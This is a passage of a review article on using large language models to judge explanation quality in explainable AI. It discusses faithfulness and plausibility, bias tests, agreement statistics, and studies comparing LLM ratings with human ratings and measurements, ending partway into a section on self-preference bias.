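# Large language models as judges of explanation quality: biases and their effect on comparing explanation methods

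## Explanations, explanation methods and LLM judges

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to account for what trained models do. Many classifiers that decide on loans, job applications or customer offers are too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of the output of such a model, called the explained model. The account can be a list of numbers, a what-if case or a paragraph of prose. The method and the explained model are separate pieces of software, so an account can read well and still be wrong about the decision.

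Researchers compare explanation methods to find out which produces the best explanations. They first relied on human raters and formulas. Increasingly, they prompt a large language model (LLM), a text-generating system such as GPT or Claude, to score, compare or test the explanations. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

### One prediction, several explanations

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives a simplified example of a classifier that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. A 22-year-old renter asks for 3,632 euros to buy a car, and the model predicts good credit risk.

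SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) assigns each input feature a share of the prediction, using a rule from cooperative game theory. It averages the change that a feature brings to the prediction over all possible combinations of the other features. The shares add up exactly to the gap between this prediction and the model's expected output:

prediction = expected output + share of feature 1 + share of feature 2 + …

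In the loan case, the credit amount gets +0.13, which pushes toward bad risk. Age gets −0.12, renting gets −0.04, and the loan's purpose (a car) and the applicant's recorded sex get −0.03 each.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a similar list in a different way. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the closest copies. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. SHAP and LIME are both feature attribution methods, but they can disagree. Gaddamwar (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications*, ran both on a phone subscriber to whom a model gave a 0.941 probability of cancelling ("churning"). SHAP ranked the customer's short time with the company far ahead of every other feature.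 Gaddamwar treats agreement between the two methods on the top features as a reason for more confidence in them.

A counterfactual is a change to the input that would flip the output. For the loan applicant, it might be "credit amount 3,632 → 9,000 euros: bad credit risk" (the 9,000 is an invented figure). DiCE, a widely used program, generates several counterfactuals at once.

The last form is a written rationale. Cedro and Martens give two for the same applicant. One is a flat description that puts each SHAP value into a sentence, and the other is a connected narrative.

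| Form | What the reader gets | Length |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Five features, each with a signed number | One line |
| LIME | The same layout, with its own numbers | One line |
| Counterfactual | A changed input and the new output | One line per case |
| Description | The five SHAP numbers in near-identical sentences | About 75 words |
| Narrative | Order and direction of the effects, without the SHAP numbers | About 115 words |

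The narrative is the longest of these explanations and the only attribution-based one that gives no attribution scores. The explanations therefore differ in length, polish and how much of their content is numerical, and none of these differences depends on how well each explanation describes the classifier.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

"Good explanation" can mean at least three things. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the explained model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it sounds to its reader. People confuse these two most, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates them. Simulatability is how much the explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on other inputs.

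A letter to a rejected borrower can have plausibility and lack faithfulness. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five LLMs turn SHAP values into letters to people whom a classifier had turned down, using four datasets. One was German Credit, a record of loan applications from the 1970s. In that data some facts that sound bad count in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no known savings, even a credit history with the label "critical". The model gpt-4o-mini never described these correctly. It is easy to see why, since "you have no checking account, and this counted against you" is just what a reader expects to hear from a bank. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Across all the datasets, the two smallest models presented 51–59% of favourable features as reasons for the rejection,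 against 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6. (Their yardstick is the SHAP output, which is itself only an account of the classifier. A letter that matches SHAP perfectly inherits whatever SHAP got wrong.)

The same letter also fails on simulatability, because a reader who believed it would expect the classifier to favour applicants with a checking account and would predict other cases wrongly. An explanation can also be true and still not help the reader predict anything. In a sample dialogue from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a system tells an applicant, "Your loan was denied because key factors negatively impacted your application." That sentence is true of practically any refusal, so nobody could use it on its own to predict the next one.

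An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) includes a DiCE explanation for a phone customer who a classifier predicts will stay. In one of its counterfactuals, the prediction flips if the customer adds online backup and paperless billing and their total charges to date rise from $221.35 to $8,284.91. Even at the highest monthly charge in the dataset, $118.75, that increase would take more than five and a half years. The counterfactual may be exactly right about the classifier, but it is close to absurd as an explanation to the customer.

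### Why researchers turned to LLM judges

Researchers seldom ask people whether an explanation works, though this is the obvious way to find out. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability in the Scopus database and identified only 128 (0.7%) that included a human study. A keyword search can miss studies, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. The 128 studies were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many used college students where the intended users were pilots or doctors, and many asked participants little more than whether an output was "explainable", yes or no.

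Researchers use LLM judges partly because human ratings are expensive. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations on eight qualities, for a total of 2,304 ratings. Their LLM judge produced 138,016 ratings.

Human evaluation also has a problem that more money would not solve. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Measuring whether users do better at their task does not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The argument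 about ratings also applies to an LLM judge that sees only the explanation's text, so replacing people with such a judge would not solve the problem.

Automatic metrics don't rely on human opinion, but they have other problems. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every faithfulness metric is a proxy with its own assumptions, because no one can observe a model's reasoning directly. A common proxy deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Faithfulness metrics disagree with each other, sometimes badly. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method that ranks first on one metric often ranks last on another. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for document-reading models, found that the rankings from two faithfulness metrics did not correlate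 with those from the others. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), drawing on eleven surveys, reports that researchers rarely acknowledge metric disagreement.

Older text metrics are even weaker for written rationales. BLEU and ROUGE count word overlap with a reference answer, which rarely exists for explanations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so it falls when the text repeats itself. Cedro and Martens showed that tautological text with no explanatory content can match or beat real explanations on such measures.

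LLM judges seemed to solve both problems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), adds that a judge can adapt its criteria to the task, give written reasons and be rerun at little cost. However, the 80% figure measures agreement about which chat answer people like better, and liking is much closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

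Researchers have since used the method in XAI. Kim (2026), in *CARRE*, had two LLM judges from different vendors score 135 explanations of churn predictions, and mean scores ranged from 4.02 to 5.00 out of 5. One judge's "actionability" scores were at the top of the scale, so they could not distinguish good explanations from better ones.

### Judging formats and prompts

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three formats for LLM judges. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one explanation. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two explanations or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct answer to check against.

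The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from ten per prediction with five explanation methods to forty-five with ten. Single scores scale better but can miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. A reference answer helps a great deal where one exists. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. For explanations, the closest equivalent is the SHAP output behind a narrative, and the explained model's actual reasoning is never available as a reference.

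Judgments in one format also do not convert reliably into another. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may score A at 5 and B at 4 but not choose A when comparing the two side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Which method ranks highest can therefore depend on the format, even apart from any particular bias.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, a judge prompt combines the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to judge and sometimes a reference. The prompt behind the DiCE example above first assigns the judge a persona, an end user without technical background. It then names the task, the dataset, the type of classifier and the prediction, lists five of the customer's feature values, and gives the three counterfactuals. Eight questions follow, each requiring a score from 1 to 7 and a justification of at most 15 words. One is how closely the explanation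 reflects "the real reasoning of the ML model". The prompt gives the judge no access to that model and no further predictions from it. It also omits how long the customer has been with the company, which Gaddamwar found to be the strongest churn signal in a classifier of the same type on the same dataset.

### Perturbation tests of bias

Bias is one of the ways a judge can be wrong. A judge is biased with respect to a feature of a text if that feature is irrelevant to quality but changing it alone changes the verdict. We can therefore test for bias without knowing the right verdict, by changing the feature and checking whether the verdict changes.

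Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built this into an automated framework, CALM. Let the judge receive an instruction I, a question Q and a response R, and let g be an edit that leaves the quality of the response alone. The test compares two verdicts:

y = Judge(I, Q, R) and ŷ = Judge(I, Q, g(R))

In a pairwise test, the edit changes only one of the two responses. Some edits change the instruction instead, for instance by adding the claim that 90% of people prefer the first answer. The robustness rate is the share of cases in which the verdicts before and after the edit, y and ŷ, are the same. The baseline is the consistency rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets an identical prompt twice. Without this baseline, random changes in the verdict would be mistaken for bias.

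The test depends on the edit g, which must be large enough to reveal a bias but must not alter the substance of the text, because a changed verdict would then be reasonable. Ye and colleagues had another LLM, GPT-4o, write many of the edits under instructions to preserve the meaning, so their figures are reliable only to the extent that it did so. This can be difficult, for example when the edit has to lengthen a text without adding content.

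Their catalogue lists twelve biases. Several apply directly to explanations: judges can be influenced by a text's position, verbosity, fake citations or emotional tone; they can overlook faulty reasoning when the final answer is right; and they can favour their own writing or a text they know has been revised. Even the advanced models among the six judges they tested kept significant biases on some tasks.

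Zheng and colleagues had run simpler versions a year earlier. To test position bias, they sampled GPT-3.5 twice on the same question, which gave two answers of nearly equal quality, and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. They tested verbosity bias by padding numbered lists with rephrased copies of the items already in them. They also saw GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favour their own answers more than humans did, but had too little data to call it a bias. All three judges are long obsolete, so the percentages no longer apply. The position test was also deliberately hard, with answers that people could not always tell apart. Competing explanations of one prediction are often this close in quality, and that is when an irrelevant feature is most likely to decide the outcome. Zheng and colleagues' remedy for position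 bias was to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agreed.

### Measures of agreement

Three statistics recur in this literature.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when a judge puts explanations in the same order as people do, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that scores every explanation far too high can still reach 1.

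Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance. With observed agreement *a* and chance agreement *c*, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For example, two raters who each approve 90% of explanations at random will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is zero.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and Gaddamwar's churn classifiers reached 0.83 to 0.84. For an LLM judge, the cases would be good and bad explanations, which someone must have labeled independently of the judge.

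## How well LLM ratings of explanations match people and measurements

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to show it an explanation and ask for scores. Researchers have compared these scores with human ratings of the same explanations, and occasionally with measurements on the model being explained. In six studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement ranged from near-perfect to none. Much of that range comes from differences in what the judge was asked to score and how the researchers measured agreement.

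### LIME, similar examples and no explanation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, trained a small neural network to distinguish two species of iris using four measurements of the flower. People and two LLMs, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, then judged six flowers under three conditions: with a LIME explanation, with similar examples, and with no explanation as a control. The similar examples were flowers from the training data that resembled the one being judged, shown with the network's predictions for them.

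For each flower, the judge guessed the species and then rated five statements from 1 to 5: that the explanation was understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy. Thirty-eight people, mostly researchers and students, took part, and Wang and colleagues collected 38 responses from each LLM to match.

The 38 people and both LLMs distinguished the missing explanation from the real ones on all five statements. People's ratings of LIME and similar examples did not differ significantly on any statement, but GPT-4o's differed on all five and Mistral's on four. A researcher who used GPT-4o to choose between these two methods would therefore have found one better, a result that people's ratings did not support. GPT-4o's ratings of LIME did not differ significantly from people's, but its ratings of similar examples did on every statement except the one about understandability.

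The size of GPT-4o's distinction between the two methods is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues report F-values, which divide the variation between conditions by the variation within them. F-values ran from about 22 to 29 for people and from 5,036 to 6,071 for GPT-4o. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the 38 people differ from one another, whereas GPT-4o's 38 responses come from one model that gives nearly the same answer each time. With so little variation within each condition, even a small difference between conditions produces a very large F-value. The tests show that GPT-4o distinguishes the methods consistently, but they don't establish that the difference in its ratings is large.

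The species guesses raise another doubt about GPT-4o's ratings. People's accuracy depended on whether they had an explanation, but GPT-4o's did not vary detectably across the three conditions (F = 1.00). GPT-4o therefore rated how useful each explanation was for a decision that it apparently made equally well without one. It probably did not need the explanations because every prompt also contained the flower's measurements and the average measurements of both species. In one example, the petal is 5.6 cm long, and the species averages are 5.6 cm and 4.3 cm. The instructions told judges to rely on the explanation alone, but nothing forced GPT-4o to do so, and LLM simulators have the same weakness.

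### XAI-Arena

XAI-Arena, the framework of Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues, works on a far larger scale. They trained logistic regression models, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks on many synthetic datasets and three real ones (tumour measurements, phone customers and Californian house prices). They then explained the models with five methods. SHAP, LIME and DiCE explain single predictions, while partial dependence plots (PDP) and permutation importance describe the model as a whole. PDP shows how the output changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much performance falls when one feature's values are shuffled.

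GPT-5.4 rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions. The prompt assigned it one of four personas: a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. This gave 17,252 evaluation records with eight ratings each. The main analysis uses the 9,988 records in which the judge saw only text. Of these, 484 concern real data and 9,504 concern synthetic data. The synthetic features don't represent anything real, so a manager could probably do little with an explanation of a prediction based on them.

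The table gives the average rating and the highest-rated method for each dimension. The last two columns give omega squared, an estimate of the share of variation in the ratings associated with the explanation method or with the persona. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues computed the two separately.

| Dimension | Mean rating | Top method | Share tied to method | Share tied to persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
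| Clarity | 5.70 | DiCE | 0.109 | 0.596 |
| Perceived simplicity | 5.03 | Permutation importance | 0.189 | 0.711 |
| Interpretability | 4.82 | Permutation importance | 0.135 | 0.630 |
| Faithfulness | 4.23 | SHAP | 0.869 | 0.071 |
| Task adequacy | 4.09 | SHAP | 0.653 | 0.214 |
| Trust calibration | 3.77 | Permutation importance | 0.519 | 0.304 |
| Transparency | 3.03 | SHAP | 0.814 | 0.037 |
| Actionability | 2.89 | DiCE | 0.323 | 0.467 |

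The main practical conclusion of Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues is that no method is best in every case. The last two columns also show that the persona matters far more than the method on the three dimensions about ease of understanding, but hardly matters on faithfulness and transparency, where the method accounts for most of the variation. Perceived simplicity drops by 1.84 points on average when the judge plays an end user instead of a developer.

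For the four methods that come with plots, the judge's ratings were higher on all eight dimensions when its input included a plot along with the text. DiCE has no plot in this study, so a benchmark that mixed text-only explanations with ones that include plots would put DiCE at a disadvantage unrelated to its counterfactuals.

### What the correlation of 0.693 measures

The main result of XAI-Arena's human validation is a Spearman correlation of 0.693 between the LLM judge's ratings and people's. The 48 paid raters all saw the same six explanations for one phone customer, but the correlation covers only the four text-only explanations: a SHAP and a DiCE explanation of the neural network's prediction, and the same pair for the gradient-boosted trees. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the human ratings and the LLM ratings separately for each of these four explanations on each of the eight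 dimensions, which gives 32 pairs of averages. The LLM's average pools all four personas, so the study does not test whether the simulated manager rates explanations as managers do. The two averages in a pair typically differ by 0.87 points, and the LLM's ratings are slightly higher overall.

The correlations within single dimensions look very different from one another:

| Dimension | Correlation over four explanations |
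|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | 1.000 |
| Transparency | 1.000 |
| Faithfulness | 0.800 |
| Interpretability | 0.632 |
| Clarity | 0.389 |
| Actionability | −0.894 |

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory. Four explanations can be ranked in only 24 ways without ties, so a judge that ranked them at random would match people perfectly one time in 24 and would reach 0.8 or more one time in six. So neither the perfect scores nor the −0.894 is strong evidence of how well a judge agrees with people.

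The pooled correlation is based on 32 pairs, but it mixes two kinds of agreement. People and the judge can agree on which qualities the explanations have, for instance that they are clear but give little help in deciding what to do. They can also agree on which explanations are better, for instance that SHAP's are clearer than DiCE's. Only the second kind helps anyone choose a method. In the main results, the judge's average rating for clarity is nearly three points higher than for actionability. If people's ratings show a similar gap, the pooled correlation will be high whether or not people and the judge agree on how SHAP compares with DiCE.

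An extreme case, which is not in the paper, shows how far this can go. Suppose people and the judge put the eight dimensions in the same order, with gaps so wide that the scores on different dimensions never overlap. Suppose also that on every dimension the judge ranks the four explanations in exactly the reverse of the human order. The differences in rank within a dimension are then 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, or 160 over eight dimensions, and Spearman's formula gives

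ρ = 1 − (6 × 160) / (32 × (32² − 1)) ≈ 0.97

A judge that was wrong about the explanations every time would therefore still score 0.97. We cannot use the actual score of 0.693 to determine whether the judge and people agree about methods, though it does not mean that the judge was wrong about the explanations. Subtracting each dimension's average before computing the correlation would remove the problem, as would computing correlations within each dimension over a few dozen explanations instead of four.

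In the full data, the judge rated DiCE 0.40 points above SHAP on actionability. The human study contained only these two methods, so the strongly negative correlation between human and judge ratings of actionability suggests that people leaned toward SHAP for this customer. That preference would be understandable if the counterfactuals were as far-fetched as the DiCE example with over $8,000 in charges. A counterfactual is phrased as advice, so a judge may rate it as actionable even when nobody could act on it.

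The human study also left out LIME, PDP and permutation importance, so three of the five methods the judge ranked, including the one it placed first on three dimensions, have no human check.

### Rated faithfulness and measured faithfulness

Human ratings could not validate the judge's faithfulness ratings, because people cannot see what drove the explained model's output. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues therefore compared the judge's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with measurements on the explained models.

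One measurement was a feature-removal test, the common proxy for faithfulness. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that matter, removing them should change the model's output a lot, so faithfulness ratings should rise with the test score. Their correlation was −0.127, close to zero and negative when it should be positive. For classification alone, it was −0.004.

The other measurements concerned stability, which is whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with stability, at 0.664 to 0.749 depending on how it was measured. But the judge saw one explanation at a time and never saw the altered inputs, so it could not observe stability, and the correlations should not count as a success for it. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point to a simpler source, which is that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME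 and the judge generally rated SHAP as more faithful. In a pool of SHAP and LIME explanations, any two quantities on which SHAP tends to beat LIME will correlate.

How did the judge come to prefer SHAP so strongly? The prompt names the explanation method and the type of explained model. An LLM has absorbed a large literature that praises SHAP for its theoretical guarantees, criticises LIME as unstable and describes linear models as transparent. It could rate faithfulness from those names without examining the explanation at all. No experiment in the paper tests this, so it remains a hypothesis, but several results fit it:

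- SHAP's faithfulness ratings were 2.23 points above LIME's on a seven-point scale, although both methods produce a list of features with signed numbers.
- The method alone accounts for 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, which leaves little room for anything specific to the individual explanation.
- Explanations of logistic regression scored 1.57 points higher on transparency than explanations of neural networks.

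Each of these could also arise without bias. Linear models are easier to explain, and LIME's lists look a little different because they give ranges of values ("5.00 < petal length ≤ 5.60"). Running the same prompts with the names removed or swapped would be an easy way to test whether bias is the cause.

Agreement among LLM judges does not show whether they are rating the explanations or repeating the reputations of the explanation methods. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also sent all 9,988 text-only prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4, and they conclude that the judges capture broadly similar patterns. GPT-5.4's and Claude's ratings correlated at 0.707 on faithfulness and 0.797 on perceived simplicity, but only 0.394 on task adequacy. Mistral's faithfulness ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at 0.569 and with Claude's at 0.418. On interpretability, which the prompt defines as how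 understandable the explanation is overall, the correlations were only 0.183 and −0.015. Judges that had learned the same reputations would produce this pattern, in which Mistral agreed fairly well with the others on faithfulness, which none of them could observe, but hardly at all on interpretability, which all of them could judge from the text.

### Criteria that judges track well and badly

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on individual criteria. Four models that accept images and text saw a few labelled examples, then classified pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. They explained each answer in one of four formats: free text, a list of visual features, if–then rules, or axioms in a formal logic. A small GPT-5 reasoning model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Three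 of the researchers scored a sample of 192 explanations by hand, with two scoring each one.

| Criterion | Correlation with people | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Covers what is salient in the image | 0.741 | 0.67 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.732 | 0.28 |
| Follows the format instructions | 0.729 | 0.56 |
| Names features that set the class apart | 0.656 | 0.87 |
| Logical coherence | 0.624 | 0.56 |
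| Specificity | 0.607 | 0.65 |
| Conciseness | 0.498 | 0.20 |
| Free of hallucinated claims | 0.376 | 0.47 |
| Counts things correctly | 0.234 | 0.87 |

Each correlation covers one criterion over 192 explanations, so these figures avoid the mixing of dimensions that undermines the 0.693, but they pool the four formats. The judge gave the logic axioms an average of 2.97 for coherence, against 4.72 or more for the other formats. If the researchers also gave the axioms low scores, that agreement raises the correlation. This is fine for comparing formats, but the figures may be too optimistic for someone who wants to rank two free-text explanations of the same image.

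Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low correlations for conciseness and hallucination to a ceiling effect, since nearly all scores were close to 5 and left few differences to rank. The small average error on conciseness supports this account. It is less convincing for hallucination, where the error is more than twice as large. Missed faults also do the most harm on this criterion, because readers often cannot tell that an explanation is false, though they can see when it is wordy. They say counting was also hard for the human raters. They do not report how often the raters agreed with each other, so it is unclear how close 0.741 is to the best possible score.

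Ratings on the same criteria depended on which model was the judge. Under the same conditions, a Qwen model's ratings correlated with the GPT judge's at 0.691 on comprehensibility and 0.169 on counting.

The judge's scores for naming distinguishing features also correlated with whether the classification was right, at 0.21 to 0.35 depending on the format. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that models explain well when they have found the right evidence. But the judge had access to the image and could often detect a wrong label, which may have lowered its score for the explanation. An explanation may also name a feature that distinguishes the class even if the model did not base its answer on that feature.

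#### Passing nearly everything

High agreement can also come from a judge that barely distinguishes between explanations. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied explanations of why a program fails a test. Twelve people with a software background read 24 explanations written by gpt-5-mini, three for each of eight bugs, along with a short description of each bug's true cause. They marked each explanation pass or fail on four criteria, as did three LLM judges (gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast).

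Porbeck and colleagues report that the judges agreed with people on 74% to 88% of labels for the three criteria about causes and actions, and on 58% for brevity. They conclude that LLM judges are a reliable proxy on everything except brevity. The last column below shows how often a judge would agree with people if it passed every explanation, a comparison they do not make.

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Judges agree with people | "Always pass" agrees with people |
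|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Clear causal chain | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Actionability | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

The table averages the three judges. Scoring each judge separately on the four criteria gives twelve results, and in eleven of them a rule of always answering "pass" does as well as the judge or better. Grok passed every explanation on actionability. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and the published percentages imply a kappa below 0.2 in all twelve cases.

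This does not prove that the judges are bad at the task, because the sample barely tested them. The published consistency figures imply that, for each of the 24 explanations, at least half of the twelve people gave a pass on each of the first three criteria. The sample therefore could not show whether a judge would catch an explanation that most people reject on those criteria.

Brevity is the exception. People failed about two in five explanations on this criterion, while the LLM judges passed between 84% and 99%. People also found it the hardest criterion to apply and never reached a unanimous verdict on it. Part of the gap therefore reflects disagreement among people about what counts as brief, but the LLM judges are also clearly more tolerant of length than many people are.

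#### Legal sufficiency

Many of the explanations studied in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) were bad. The model being explained predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. Two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, picked out the passages behind the prediction, and a lawyer picked passages by hand for comparison. A second lawyer, who saw only the selected passages, judged 30 sets from ten cases on whether each set supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

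This lawyer rejected nine of ten ISR sets and seven of ten MaRC sets on both counts. Many consisted of fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". Yet MaRC had ranked first among nine techniques on two standard measures of faithfulness, which is how well explanations match the classifier. An LLM judge that matched this lawyer's ratings perfectly would therefore have measured plausibility and given no information about faithfulness.

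Namazov and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 as judges, and the models' agreement with the lawyer ranged from a kappa of −0.23 to 0.40. With 30 items, these estimates are very uncertain, and the 95% interval around the best result runs from 0.05 to 0.71. The models are open-weight and date from 2024, so stronger judges might do much better. The figures also come from a single lawyer, and another might have decided some sets differently.

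When the judges received four of the lawyer's assessments as examples, with the comments in polished wording, their agreement with each other on sufficiency was 0.48 to 0.87, but their agreement with the lawyer was only 0.19 to 0.27. A researcher who had no lawyer and relied on agreement between judges would have greatly overestimated how well the judges' ratings matched a lawyer's.

#### Checking against a known answer

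The highest agreement comes from a study in which the judge was given the correct answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked LLM agents to explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a neural network that together carry out a task. Most circuits have no agreed explanation, so they used 84 small networks that other researchers had built to follow known programs, where the function of every component in the circuit was on record.

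Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each agent's description of a component with the recorded function and marked it incorrect, partly correct or correct. They also marked the agent's description of the whole task as right or wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two judges' marks because they considered crediting a false claim more harmful than undervaluing an incomplete one. Two people repeated the marking for ten tasks, which included 68 component descriptions.

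| What the judges marked | Judges with people (kappa) | People with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a component | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Description of the task | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The judges' ratings come close to people's here, and kappa shows that this isn't because the judges pass everything. But this task is much easier than the others, because the judge only has to decide whether two short texts describe the same function, not work out what the network does. There is no recorded answer to compare with for SHAP values on a churn classifier or a chatbot's account of its own reasoning.

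Across these studies, LLM judges agree with people most on qualities they can check in the material they are given: whether a text is comprehensible, keeps to the requested format, covers what an image shows or matches a reference answer. They do worse on brevity, counting and false claims. On whether an explanation is enough to act on or to decide a case, the results are either poor or based on too little evidence to trust. The only direct measurement of faithfulness is almost unrelated to the judges' ratings.

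### The case for screening

None of the researchers who compared LLM judges with people on explanation methods propose replacing human evaluation. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLMs should complement it and are not ready to replace it. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues describe the judge as an additional layer of evaluation. They say it can evaluate thousands of combinations of dataset, model and method that no human study could cover, find systematic patterns, and show where a human study would be worthwhile.

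The evidence for LLM ratings is strongest when explanations have gross faults. GPT-4o and Mistral both rated having no explanation as worse than having one. The image judge marked down the logic axioms on nearly every criterion. On one legal case, where ISR had extracted 25 meaningless snippets, all three judges agreed with the lawyer, even though their overall agreement was very weak.

Unlike the other studies, Porbeck and colleagues checked whether high-scoring explanations were useful. They had LLMs repair the faulty programs using the explanations, and sorted the attempts by explanation score. In the largest batch, DeepSeek's repairs passed the previously failing test 89.1% of the time with explanations from the top quarter and 34.1% with explanations from the bottom quarter. Without any explanation, the rate was 50.0%, so the explanations in the bottom quarter may have made the repairs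 worse. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

One reason for caution is that two of the six criteria in the score were mechanical checks, for reading level and for references to the code, rather than LLM judgments. Another is that the same model wrote the explanation, judged it and made the repair. Also, some of the twelve bugs were presumably easier than others, and an easy bug is easier both to explain and to fix. Still, the scores gave some information about usefulness, at a small fraction of the cost of a user study.

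Screening with LLM ratings can also discard a good method, and no one will notice because human raters never see it. A shortlist based on XAI-Arena's faithfulness ratings would have dropped LIME, which came last by a wide margin. The feature-removal test does not support dropping it, and the human study did not include LIME.

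## Preference for fluent and plausible explanations

An LLM judge can rate an explanation highly for reasons unrelated to the explained model, and one likely reason is how the explanation is written. A judge has fluency bias if it scores smoothly written text higher when the content is no better. Such a judge would favour the loan applicant's narrative over the SHAP list it was based on, even if the smoother wording did not help anyone predict the classifier's output.

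Fluent text is not always plausible, since a paragraph can read smoothly without supporting any conclusion. The evidence that plausible support misleads judges is considerably stronger than the evidence that fluency alone does.

### Preference training and familiar text

One proposed cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. If people often chose the more polished answer when they couldn't tell which was more accurate, the model learns to write polished answers, and it may also favor them when it acts as a judge.

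Training may exaggerate people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and compared models' preferences with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper traces the models' biases to patterns in the preference data.

The other proposed cause is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of N tokens:

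perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Low-perplexity text is close to what the model itself might have written. If judges give higher scores to such text, they will tend to favour their own writing even if they do not recognise it as theirs.

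### Perplexity and self-preference

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people compared answers from two models. They first measured how strongly eight LLMs favoured their own answers:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people did)

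GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other model's. The difference between these two rates is 0.520.

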